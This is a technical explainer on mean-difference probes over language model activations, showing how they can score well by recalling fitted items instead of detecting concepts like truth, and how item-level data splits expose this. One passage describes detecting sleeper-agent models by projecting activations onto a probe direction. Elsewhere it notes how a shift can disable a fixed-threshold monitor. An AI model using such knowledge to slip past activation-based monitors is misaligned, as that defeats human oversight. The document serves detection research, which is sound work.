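# When a mean-difference probe recognises individual items instead of a concept

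## What a mean-difference probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, most often a language model, to find out whether that activity reflects some property of the input. The mean-difference probe, also called a difference-in-means or mass-mean probe, is about the simplest kind. Researchers average the activity over examples that have the property and subtract the average over examples that lack it. They have used it to look for truth, refusal and signs of hidden bad behaviour. The probe can also score well by picking out the particular examples that went into the two averages, or facts that the model stores one by one, even if nothing in the score depends on the property named in the label. No single study defines this failure and the literature has no settled name for it, so its parts need exact definitions first.

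### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector step by step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

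h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small network that acts on each position separately, often retrieves stored facts. Each layer adds to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at layer 15 is the starting vector plus everything the first fifteen layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

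A single activation therefore mixes information about the word at that position, the sentence's topic and grammar, and perhaps whether the sentence is true. A probe receives all of this together, and the researcher has to choose where to read it.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an experiment to choose which activations to read. They gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family a prompt that ended in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Then they swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Chicago" replaced by "Toronto", one layer and position at a time, and recorded how far each swap moved the model towards answering "TRUE". The influential activations fell into three groups: over the city name, over the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and where the model was about to answer. They took the second group to hold a summary of the statement,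 and for the 13-billion-parameter model they read the activation over the full stop at layer 15.

The position at which activations are read matters. When the activations came from the last word instead of the full stop, their largest variation sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

### Items, concepts and two kinds of transformation

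The Toronto sentence follows the template "The city of X is in Y," which this report uses as its running example. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement for each large city on a list. They used each country as often in the false statements as in the true ones, so that an ending such as "China" would not help predict the label.

The *item* in such a statement is the city-country pair, such as Toronto–Canada or Chicago–Canada, which stays the same while the sentence around it changes. The *concept* is the property that the probe is meant to detect, here truth. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that is reusable across contexts. Reuse matters here because truth should apply to statements about Toronto, statements about cities not used to fit the probe, and statements that mention no city.

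Researchers can change a sentence while keeping the same item. A *label-preserving transformation* changes the wording, format or language but not the correct label. A *label-reversing transformation*, such as negation, flips the label.

| Version | Toronto–Canada | Chicago–Canada |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of X is in Y." | true | false |
| "X is a city in Y." (rewording) | true | false |
| "The city of X is not in Y." (negation) | false | true |

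Either change also leaves its own trace, called the *transformation marker*. For example, every negated sentence contains "not", and the activation at the full stop will probably reflect that, regardless of the pair or the label.

### Direction, score and threshold

Write μ₊ for the mean activation over the positive examples (true statements) and μ₋ for the mean over the negative ones. The probe's direction is

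d = μ₊ − μ₋

and the score of a new activation h is d·h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The score rises as h moves along the line from the false average towards the true one. The threshold sits halfway between the two means,

t = d·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2

and the probe labels h positive when d·h exceeds t. Expanding the squared distances shows that this is the same rule as assigning h to whichever mean lies nearer. Marks and Tegmark reach the threshold by another route: they first subtract the average of all activations and then cut at zero, which gives the midpoint when both classes are the same size.

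They also use a corrected version, which multiplies d by the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the activations vary together around their class means). This is linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s. They apply the corrected version to held-out statements from the training dataset and the plain version to every other dataset, so the study's in-dataset and transfer figures come from slightly different classifiers.

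The usual measures of a probe's performance are accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Accuracy is the share of examples that land on the right side of the threshold. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed.

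The two can disagree badly once the inputs change. Take invented scores of 3 and 1 for two true statements, −1 and −3 for two false ones, and a threshold of 0. Accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. Now suppose that a rewording adds the same marker m to every activation. Each score becomes d·h + d·m, a shift by a constant, say −5. The true statements now score −2 and −4, the false ones −6 and −8. All four fall below the threshold, the probe calls everything false, and accuracy drops to 50%. AUROC stays at 1, because a constant added to both sides of a comparison cancels. (It cancels only if all the inputs carry the marker. Pool the original and the reworded statements, and AUROC falls to 13/16, about 0.81.)

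Accuracy can also hide a worse result on negated statements. If the score follows the city-country pair and "not" only shifts it by the same −5, the scores are again −2, −4, −6 and −8, but the two lowest now belong to the true statements. Accuracy is 50%, as it could be if the probe had lost the signal. AUROC is 0 because the signal is intact but reversed, with every false statement scoring above every true one. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, while AUROC alone doesn't reveal a shift that would disable a monitor with a fixed threshold.

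### Why researchers use it

A mean-difference probe is calculated from two averages, and the calculation has no settings to tune. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, finds its weights by optimisation, and its user normally also sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The user of a mean-difference probe still chooses the layer and token position, so trying forty layers and reporting the best one is a form of tuning.

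Marks and Tegmark add a geometric argument. Suppose that truth lies along one direction in activation space, and that another feature, such as city size, lies along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. If the classes separate cleanly, logistic regression converges on the boundary with the widest margin, which tilts away from the truth direction. The difference of means, d, does not tilt if the other feature varies independently of the label. But any feature whose average differs between the two classes enters d in proportion to that difference, and with few examples, chance differences between the cities in each class may be enough to produce this effect.

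Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues showing that if the class means are equal, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess under the usual convex measures of error. So if a linear probe can do better than a constant guess by these measures, the class means must differ. The theorem does not identify which property of the inputs made the labels predictable.

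Early results were encouraging. On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probes generalised to other true/false datasets about as well as the alternatives did. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors on maths questions if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The correct answer doesn't depend on the name, so a probe for correctness should give the same result with or without "Bob", even when the model answers incorrectly. Simple probes did so, including on problems harder than those used for fitting, and the abstract of the first version reported that a difference-in-means classifier "generalizes best".

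The 2024 revision of the paper changed that ranking. Its abstract ranks logistic regression on contrast pairs first, where each pair is two copies of an input with opposite answers attached. This method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between contexts where the model was truthful and contexts where it was not, and 75% on the harder questions. The result on harder questions is still some evidence here, because a probe cannot succeed on them merely by matching them to the questions it was fitted on.

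Researchers still use the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains it alongside logistic regression, a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes by the widest margin) and a small neural network. The study groups it with the support vector machine as a "geometry-oriented" method, which assumes that a flat boundary separates true statements from false ones.

Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's group computed d from prompts unrelated to the trigger. These prompts paired a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous with the answer "yes" in the positive examples and "no" in the negative ones. Projecting the activations onto d separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%.

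### From separation to representation

MacDiarmid's group suggested that the detector in the sleeper-agent study works because triggered and untriggered prompts produce activations so far apart that many directions separate them. If so, the AUROC is real and the detector works on those models, but the wording of the question that produced d explains little of its performance. The result doesn't by itself show that d stands for danger, or for the model's awareness of its own bad intent.

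The usual inference is that if a probe separates the classes, the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues warn about one gap in this inference: the model may not use the information that a probe can decode. They also defend probes as detectors, because a safety filter can flag dangerous inputs without any account of the mechanism. That seems right, but a filter also has to work on inputs that weren't available when it was fitted, so it matters what its score depends on.

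The probe may depend on a *correlated attribute*, a general property other than the concept that agrees with the label on the fitting data. For cities and countries, an obvious candidate is how often the two names occur together in ordinary text. Such an attribute also applies to new cities, so relying on it is a different fault from *item recall*, where the probe succeeds on an input because of something specific to that item.

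A mean-difference probe can recognise individual items. μ₊ averages the activations of particular true statements, so d contains traces of Toronto and Canada along with whatever those statements have in common. A reworded sentence about Toronto then gets a high score because it resembles a sentence that went into the average. That score is not evidence that the probe detects truth, and the advantage disappears for cities absent from the fitting set.

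Recall of individual items can also occur in the model. During training, the model may have stored a separate association for each pair, such as Toronto with Canada and Baghdad with Iraq, and the activation over the full stop may reflect whether the sentence matches the stored entry. The probe can then succeed on a city it was never fitted on, because the model has an entry for that city too. But the activation would not show whether a sentence is true when the pair has no entry, as with an invented town that the prompt has just placed in a country, and it would not change when "not" is added to the sentence. Testing on new cities is therefore a fair way to detect recall in the probe, but it does little to detect recall in the model.

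## How single items enter the mean difference

Using a simplified model of an activation, we can calculate by hand how much of a probe's score could come from the fitted items alone.

### An additive model of an activation

Suppose that every activation is a sum:

h = y·c + u_i + noise

The label y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The concept vector c is the same for all items, so it shifts true and false statements in opposite directions. The item vector u_i is specific to item i, such as Toronto–Canada. It has D independent components, each with mean zero and variance s², so its squared length is about D·s². Noise is any difference between two versions of the same item with the same label, and the first formulas omit it.

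No language model works exactly like this. Paris–France and Lyon–France share a country, so their item vectors shouldn't be independent, and a model may encode "true" a little differently for different items. But the set-up is standard in statistics. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, treated each observation as a class average plus random noise. They had tumour classification in mind, with thousands of gene measurements on a few dozen samples. A probe fitted to a few dozen statements in thousands of dimensions is a similar case.

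Now fit the probe on n positive and n negative items, each of which appears once. Write ū₊ and ū₋ for the average item vector in each class. The class means are c + ū₊ and −c + ū₋, and subtracting them gives

d = 2c + (ū₊ − ū₋)

The part in brackets is left over from the particular items. Each of its components has variance 2s²/n, so its squared length is about 2D·s²/n. It shrinks as the researcher adds items, but no finite number of independent items removes it. (A paired design, which puts every item into both averages, cancels it.)

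### A probe with no concept to find

Set c = 0, as if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The probe's direction is then ū₊ − ū₋, and a fitted positive item j gets the score

d·u_j = |u_j|²/n + (dot products of u_j with the other 2n − 1 items)/n

where the products with negative items carry a minus sign. The item's product with itself contributes D·s²/n on average. For a fitted negative item the same term is −D·s²/n, so every fitted item gets a push towards its own side.

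The other products act as interference. The dot product of two unrelated item vectors has mean zero and variance D·s⁴, because it is a sum of D products that each have variance s²·s². There are 2n − 1 of these terms, each divided by n, so their sum has variance (2n − 1)·D·s⁴/n², or about 2D·s⁴/n. Its standard deviation, or spread, is about s²·sqrt(2D/n). Two other effects hardly change this. The squared length of u_j varies from item to item, which adds about 1/n of the same variance, and the midpoint threshold is typically off from zero by 1/sqrt(2n) of the spread, which is a tenth when n is 50.

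Dividing the push by the spread gives

(D·s²/n) / (s²·sqrt(2D/n)) = sqrt(D/(2n))

The scores are roughly normally distributed, so accuracy on fitted items is about Φ(sqrt(D/(2n))), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

With D = 100, n = 50 and s² = 1, an item's product with itself is about 100, and its product with any other item is typically about 10, positive or negative. Dividing by n turns these into 2 and 0.2. The products with the 99 other items partly cancel and add up to about 2, positive or negative. The push from the item's own product therefore equals the spread from the others, so the ratio is 1 and the probe classifies about 84% of the fitted items correctly. An unseen item has no product with itself in the sum, so its score centres on zero and accuracy is 50%.

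Accuracy on fitted items for other values, still with no concept present, is roughly:

| Items per class | D = 20 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 50 | 67% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 59% | 69% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 59% | 76% |

Every cell would be 50% on unseen items. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of how language models represent reasoning and memorisation, reports a case close to c = 0, although it used logistic regression. Its control probe, trained on 1,024-dimensional activations with shuffled labels, had an accuracy of 48.75% and an AUROC of 0.48 on held-out data.

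### Changing the wording or the label

A transformed version of an item keeps some of its item vector. Let the new item part be

r·u_j + sqrt(1 − r²)·w

where w is an unrelated vector of the same typical size. The number r is the correlation between the item parts of the two versions: 1 if the rewording leaves the item part alone, 0 if it replaces all of it. The push towards the item's original side falls to r·D·s²/n. The spread stays where it was, since w brings in as much variation as the rewording took away.

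With D = 100, n = 50 and r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.5. Accuracy is about 69% if the transformation keeps the label and about 31% if it reverses the label, because the scores stay the same while the correct answers swap. The corresponding AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.24. The activations still contain no concept, so a probe can score modestly above chance on a rewording test through item recall alone.

These figures depend on w. If the transformation halved the item vector and put nothing in its place, the push and the spread would both halve, and accuracy would stay at 84% or fall to 16%.

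The formulas also leave out the transformation marker, which can push both accuracies towards 50% but doesn't affect the AUROCs. Noise instead has the same effect as a lower r. If each component carries noise of variance σ², the r in the formulas becomes r·s²/(s² + σ²).

The n in these formulas counts items, not rows of data. Suppose a researcher writes many rewordings of the same 50 items per class, any two versions of an item have correlation 0.5, and all of them go into the averages. The size of the push on a further rewording stays the same, but the interference falls because the parts specific to one wording average out of d. The ratio therefore rises from r·sqrt(D/(2n)) towards sqrt(r)·sqrt(D/(2n)), and accuracy on new rewordings rises from 69% to about 76%, even though there is no concept to detect. Adding rewordings makes the dataset look bigger and the probe look more robust, while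 the probe only gets better at recognising the same items. Splitting the data by row would hide this problem, because rewordings of the same item could land in both the training and test sets and raise test accuracy.

### With a concept present

Put c back and take a fitted item that was positive. If a transformation keeps its label, the average score is the sum of a concept part and an item part:

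2|c|² + r·D·s²/n

If the transformation reverses the label, the concept part changes sign and the item part doesn't:

−2|c|² + r·D·s²/n

The item is now negative, so its score should be below zero. On average it is, but only if

2|c|² > r·D·s²/n

Solving for the number of items gives

n > r·D·s²/(2|c|²)

With D = 100, s² = 1, r = 0.5 and |c|² = 1, the probe needs more than 25 items per class. That is only the point at which the average reversed item lands on the right side. For accuracy the spread matters too, and it is now s·sqrt(4|c|² + 2D·s²/n), since item vectors vary along the concept direction as well as along the leftover part of d. The same example gives approximately:

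| Items per class | Fitted input | Seen item, reworded | Seen item, reversed | Unseen item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 92% | 27% | 66% |
| 25 | 96% | 88% | 50% | 72% |
| 50 | 92% | 86% | 64% | 76% |
| 200 | 87% | 84% | 78% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 84% | 83% | 84% |

As the probe improves with more items, its accuracy on the fitted inputs falls, from nearly perfect with ten items per class to 84% with a thousand. That is the accuracy the concept can support, and at that point all four columns show the same value. A very high score on a small fitting set is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found a concept.

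A score of 50% on reversed items is also ambiguous. At 25 items per class, the concept is present in the activations and in d, and accuracy on unseen items is 72%, but on reversed items the item part happens to cancel the concept part. The two parts can be estimated from the average score on reworded items and the average score on reversed items, counting a score as positive when it falls on the correct side. Half the sum of these averages estimates the concept part, 2|c|², and half their difference estimates the item part, r·D·s²/n, provided that r is about the same for both transformations and no correlated attribute affects the scores.

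The loss on unseen items is the problem that Fan and Fan analysed. They studied a classifier that rescales each feature by its standard deviation, and when all features have the same variance it is the mean-difference probe. With equal class sizes and uncorrelated noise, the error bound in their first theorem reduces to the ratio used for the last column above:

2|c|² / (s·sqrt(4|c|² + 2D·s²/n))

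Small errors in each component of the class averages accumulate over thousands of components, until the classifier does no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable in principle. Suppose c is half the difference between the true class means, with |c|² = 9, and the noise in each component has variance s² = 1. A probe with the exact concept direction would then be right 99.9% of the time. With D = 5,000 components and ten items per class, the mean-difference probe classifies about 71% of unseen items correctly, and essentially all of the items it was fitted on.

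Fan and Fan propose keeping only the features that differ clearly between the classes. Their paper concerns errors on new observations and doesn't discuss recall, but both come from the leftover term ū₊ − ū₋, which acts as interference for an unseen item and contains a stored copy of a fitted one.

### How large the item part is in real activations

The condition on n depends on the ratio of D·s² to |c|², which is the variance due to items divided by the variance due to the concept. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured a ratio of this kind for words. Their items were words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They also compared nouns used as subjects with the same nouns used as objects. Across six language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they split the variation between activations into four parts:

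| Part | Example | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Item | "walk" in any use | 19–38% |
| Class | verb, whatever the word | 1–3% |
| Interaction | "walk" as a verb, beyond the two parts above | 2–8% |
| Context | the particular sentence | 56–72% |

The item share is many times the class share. With r = 1, the formula gives a minimum of between about 3 and 19 items per class at the ends of these ranges. For a concept as strong as a grammatical class, a few hundred different items should make the item part of d unimportant. But if a concept accounts for only 0.1% of the variation, an item share of 38% would require 190 items per class just to bring the average reversed item to the correct side. These figures should not be applied directly to truth or deception, because the models are small and Houghton and colleagues divided every dimension by its standard deviation before measuring, which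 users of a plain mean-difference probe don't normally do.

Their context share acts as noise in the additive model and gives an r of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for a word that appears in a new sentence. A fixed template such as "The city of X is in Y" removes most of the variation in context, so r and the risk of recall are probably both higher between two similar templates.

The interaction share measures what a purely additive model leaves out. If the probed model encodes the label differently for each item, the activation gains a term y·v_i, with a different vector v_i for every item. A fitted item then carries u_i + v_i if it was positive, and its reversed version carries u_i − v_i. The item part of the score becomes (|u_i|² + |v_i|²)/n when the label stays the same and (|u_i|² − |v_i|²)/n when it reverses. With an item share of 30% and an interaction share of 5%, the ratio between these is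 35 to 25 instead of 30 to 30. This makes the fall below chance on reversed items slightly shallower than the additive model predicts.

Houghton and colleagues also tested whether the interaction encodes the class label. They removed the item effect and the class direction that all words share, then fitted a logistic regression probe for each word and tested it on held-out examples of that word. Accuracy at classifying nouns and verbs, averaged over words, was 90% in one large model and 94% in another, against about 50% with shuffled labels. So activations can hold a lot of label information that is specific to an item. A single mean-difference direction can't use much of this information to classify unseen items, because v_i points in a different direction for each item. Some interaction may arise simply from how networks compute. When the group trained small networks on artificial languages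 with purely additive structure, 45% of the runs with a nonlinear activation function still showed a tiny but measurable interaction.

A researcher can estimate the item part of d without any of these shares by fitting the probe twice, on two separate sets of items, and comparing the directions. The additive model predicts a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of about

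4|c|² / (4|c|² + 2D·s²/n)

This cosine is 0.5 in the running example with 50 items per class in each set, and 0 when there is no concept. It can be much higher in real models. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed mean-difference directions for 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models, using 250 pairs of matched sentences per concept, and put the estimator's noise floor at a cosine of 0.970. At that value, d can contain little accidental content, although matching the sentences helps to achieve this. A high cosine can't rule out a correlated attribute, because the attribute would be present in both sets.

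### Why the effective dimension is below the width

In the formulas, recall increases with D, and activations in current models have thousands of components. Setting D to the full number of components would exaggerate the problem, because they are neither independent nor equal in variance.

Suppose that the item vectors vary by λ₁, λ₂ and so on along a set of perpendicular directions. The push on a fitted item is then (Σλ)/n and the spread is sqrt(2Σλ²/n), so the ratio is again sqrt(D/(2n)), but with

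D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This quantity is the participation ratio. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the same formula to measure the dimensionality of a network's activations, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum of variances. It equals the total number of dimensions if all directions vary equally and 1 if all the variation lies along a single line. For 1,000 directions, ten with variance 9 and the rest with variance 0.1, the participation ratio is about 44.

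Measured values are often low. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The part of the residual stream most closely tied to the predicted next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-word answer, however wide the model was. After removing that part, Guda again used the participation ratio to decide how many of the remaining high-variance directions to group together, and got 28 to 64 on one set of prompts. The number of prompts limits such estimates, since a hundred prompts can vary along at most 99 dimensions. The estimates also describe variation between prompts in general, while the formula depends on variation between items.

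*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, because a few components have very large values. These reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In models without such outliers, it takes hundreds of directions at every depth to account for as much variance. Even at the same width, a mean-difference probe fitted to 50 items per class, with no concept separating the classes, classifies 56% of those items correctly when the effective dimension is 2 and 96% when it is 300.

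The overlap between item and class effects gives a rough cross-check on the number of directions in which items vary. Houghton and colleagues found that about 0.3% to 0.7% of the item variation lay along the class direction. If items varied equally in D directions, including the class direction, that share would be 1/D. This suggests that D is roughly 150 to 300 in models that are 768 to 2,048 components wide.

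A low effective dimension limits recall of individual items but doesn't make the probe better at detecting the concept. For the same total variance, having fewer active directions makes the inner products between unrelated items larger, which increases interference for both seen and unseen items. Rescaling each component to the same variance, a common step before fitting, usually raises the effective dimension. This reduces the interference but makes individual items easier to tell apart.

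### Logistic regression recalls more

Logistic regression can fit arbitrary labels much better than a mean difference can. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) restates Thomas Cover's 1965 result on when this is possible. If T random points lie in N dimensions and each gets a random label, some flat boundary separates the labels perfectly with probability 1 when T is no larger than N. At T = 2N the probability is one half, and for large N it drops abruptly around that point. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights finds such a boundary whenever one exists.

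The example with D = 100 and 50 items per class has 100 points in 100 dimensions, so logistic regression can reach 100% accuracy on the fitted items with no concept present, while the mean-difference probe reaches 84%. Both score 50% on unseen items. With 100 items per class, logistic regression still has an even chance of a perfect fit, while the mean-difference probe reaches about 76%.

A low participation ratio doesn't prevent logistic regression from fitting individual items. Cover's result depends on how many directions the points span, not on how much they vary along each, and an unpenalised classifier can put a very large weight on a direction with hardly any variance. In the mean-difference probe, each item enters d with a fixed weight of 1/n, however badly the probe classifies it.

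The two methods are ends of one scale. When logistic regression starts from zero weights, it gives every example a probability of one half. Each positive example then pulls the weights towards its activation and each negative one pushes them away with equal force, so the first step is along d. Later steps give more force to the examples still on the wrong side, which is how the classifier comes to fit individual items. A heavy penalty on large weights keeps the result close to the first step.

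Theory for simplified data shows when stopping there is wise. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) studied classifiers with a similar penalty. As the penalty grows, the bound on their error becomes the bound for an averaging rule equivalent to the mean difference. That rule beats less penalised classifiers when no direction dominates the variance. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) found that penalised logistic regression approaches the best possible error as the penalty grows without limit, if the classes are equally large and vary equally in every direction.

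Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and logistic regression can give less weight to directions with a lot of irrelevant variation. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, it finds the same direction as their covariance-corrected mean-difference probe. The correction is harder to apply with limited data because, as Fan and Fan note, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse when there are more dimensions than examples.

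A greater capacity for recall doesn't necessarily mean worse results on new items. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fitted mean-difference and logistic regression probes to the same medical question-answering data, at the same layers, and tested them on the held-out 20% of facts. In most styles of writing the two differed little. In the style labelled "note", the mean-difference probe was better in all four models, by an average of 0.07 in AUROC. The comparison does rule out treating a logistic regression probe's score on its own fitting data as evidence of anything. A mean-difference probe's score on its fitting data is inflated, but the formulas can estimate by how much.

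### What three readings predict in four tests

A correlated attribute enters the model as one more term. Let the activation include a·f, where f is the attribute's vector, at right angles to c, and a is +1 or −1 for each item. If a and y have correlation ρ in the fitting data, d gains 2ρ·f. On average this adds 2ρ²|f|² to the score of an item on its correct side when the transformation keeps the label, and subtracts the same amount when the transformation reverses the label but leaves the attribute alone. A reversed item is then scored correctly on average only if

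2|c|² > r·D·s²/n + 2ρ²|f|²

Adding items shrinks the middle term but doesn't change the last one. A probe that perfectly detected only the attribute would correctly classify (1 + ρ)/2 of the inputs with the label kept and (1 − ρ)/2 with it reversed. If ρ is 0.8, those accuracies are 90% and 10%. They would be the same on new items from the same source.

Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as such an attribute. Beijing and China are closely associated whether or not a sentence about them contains "not". They also found that the correlation between the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement and the statement's truth was 0.85 for statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and −0.63 for their negations. A probe that detected probability would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

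If the score depends on only one thing, the model makes these predictions:

| The score reflects | Seen item, label kept | Seen item, label reversed | Unseen item, label kept | Unseen item, label reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | high | high | high | high |
| Item recall | high | below chance | chance | chance |
| A correlated attribute that the reversal leaves unchanged | high | below chance | high | below chance |

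All three rows give the same result on seen items with the label kept, which is mostly what a row-level split tests. Unseen items with the label kept reveal item recall but can't separate the concept from a correlated attribute. Seen items with the label reversed separate the concept from both alternatives but don't show which alternative applies. Unseen items with the label reversed give a different result in each row, so a researcher who can run only one of the four tests should run that one and report both AUROC and accuracy. Mixtures give intermediate results, as in the example with 25 items per class, where a probe that did contain the concept scored 50% on reversed items.

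The second row describes recall in the probe, while recall in the language model follows the pattern in the third row. If the model uses one direction to mark every sentence that matches a stored city-country pair, that mark acts as a correlated attribute, so the probe scores below chance on negated sentences about unseen cities as well.

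## Testing the probe on items it has not seen

Researchers can check for item recall by scoring the probe on items that were not used to compute its averages. Most studies set some data aside, but the usual software splits a dataset row by row, so versions of the same item can end up in both the training and test sets.

### Splitting by row and splitting by item

A row-level split shuffles the rows and puts, say, 80% of them in the training set. If every item has two versions, a test row's partner is in the training set about 80% of the time. With four versions, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set rises to about 99%. Adding more versions per item brings a row-level split closer to testing only items the probe saw in training.

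An item-level split takes four steps:

1. Give every row an identifier for its item, shared by all versions of that item.
2. Divide the identifiers at random, and send each row wherever its identifier goes.
3. Use only the training rows to calculate the averages, the threshold and any rescaling, and to choose the layer and token position.
4. Score the test rows, and treat items instead of rows as the observations when calculating the margin of error.

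The last step matters because five versions of 40 items are closer to 40 observations than to 200.

### Which unit to hold out

Keeping all versions of an item on the same side of the train-test split is necessary but may not be enough. In Marks and Tegmark's dataset, for example, Toronto belongs to two items with opposite labels, and a split by city-country pair can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A split by city prevents this, but "Canada" still appears in both sets.

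| Rows that stay together | No longer on both sides | Still on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| All versions of one pair | Toronto–Canada | Toronto, Canada |
| All statements about one city | Toronto | Canada |
| All statements involving one country | Canada | the relation between city and country |
| All statements of one relation | "is in" | the style of the dataset |

Splitting by country is awkward because each false statement pairs a city with the wrong country. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" involves both the United States and Canada, so both countries have to be on the same side of the split. With enough false statements, nearly all the countries are linked in this way and can't be divided cleanly. The researcher can avoid this by dividing the countries first, then writing false statements that each use only countries from one side.

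The same choice arises in bigger datasets. The truth dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) covers 37 relations, such as where a person was born or who owns a company. Each subject has one true and one false statement in the same template, and the false one uses the ending of another subject in the same relation. A researcher could hold out subjects, endings or whole relations. Subjects are the smallest safe unit here, because the two statements about a subject differ only in the ending and have opposite labels.

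The right unit to hold out depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) used arithmetic problems attributed to different simulated agents, each of which could be truthful with some operators and untruthful with others. A linear probe used the activation at the equals sign to predict whether the language model's answer would be truthful. The study fitted the probe on half the operators and tested it on the other half, because a probe tested on new problems with the same operators could have succeeded by learning which agent was truthful with which operator.

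For running text, the unit to hold out is often the source text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probed activations at thousands of positions in long random sequences to recover an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden process that generated each sequence. These beliefs are similar at neighbouring positions, so a random split places test positions between very similar training positions. In this case, the choice of split made little difference to the overall fit. The median R² (the share of variation the probe explains) at the best layer was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 when the probe was fitted on one stretch of a sequence and tested on the rest, and 0.976 on sequences it had not seen. But for one type of process, only the two stricter splits showed R² falling steadily as a parameter of the process increased.

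Splitting by larger units leaves fewer groups, which makes the estimate noisier, and a low score becomes harder to explain. The direction for truth about burial places may differ somewhat from the direction for truth about birthplaces, so a probe with no item recall could still fail on a relation it was not fitted on. It is better to measure recall by comparing row-level and item-level splits of the same data, and to use larger units only for claims about transfer.

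### How leakage can push a score below chance

Leakage occurs when information about the test rows gets into the training set. It usually makes a classifier look better than it is. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, reports a case where it made a classifier look worse than it was.

Yen's concept was conflict between what a passage says and what the model remembers. The examples came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name of the same type. Each example is one item with two versions, one with the conflict and one without, so the two versions have opposite labels. Yen fitted logistic regression probes to activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

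With a row-level split, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. When Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split, it was 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88. The row-level figure is low because a test row is a near-copy of a training row with the opposite label, so a probe that recognises the example repeats the training label and gets the answer wrong. Splitting such pairs by row accidentally tests the probe on seen items with reversed labels, for which the additive model predicts scores below chance. The activations at layer 8 evidently contained plenty of information about which example the model was processing, but little that a linear probe could use to detect a conflict in a new one.

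A mean-difference probe is open to the same fault, although a pair contributes nothing to it if both versions are in the training set, where the item vector cancels. Take 400 pairs, an 80:20 split by row, D = 100 and no concept. On average 256 pairs fall entirely in the training set, 16 fall entirely in the test set, and 128 are divided between the two. Only the divided pairs leave anything in d, and each of them pushes its own test row towards the wrong side. If the two versions have the same item vector, accuracy on those 128 test rows is about

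Φ(−sqrt(100/128)) ≈ 19%

It is 50% on the other 32 test rows, which makes it 25% overall. This is close to Yen's figure only by coincidence, because D = 100 comes from the running example and Yen used logistic regression.

With a concept of strength |c|² = 1, the same leak lowers accuracy much less, from 84% to about 81%. Such leakage therefore lowers accuracy most at layers where the concept is weak, and exaggerates the difference between those layers and the rest. Yen concludes that accuracy from a leaky split shouldn't be used to choose a layer.

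The same leaky split can inflate one probe's accuracy and deflate another's. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used probes to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. One logistic regression probe used the difference between the activations for the two replies, and another used the activations for a single reply. The first version of the paper reported accuracies of 84.5% and 21.75%, which Kirin took as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each one. With the data split by pair and some smaller corrections, the accuracies became 61.5% and 54.9%, and Kirin withdrew that evidence.

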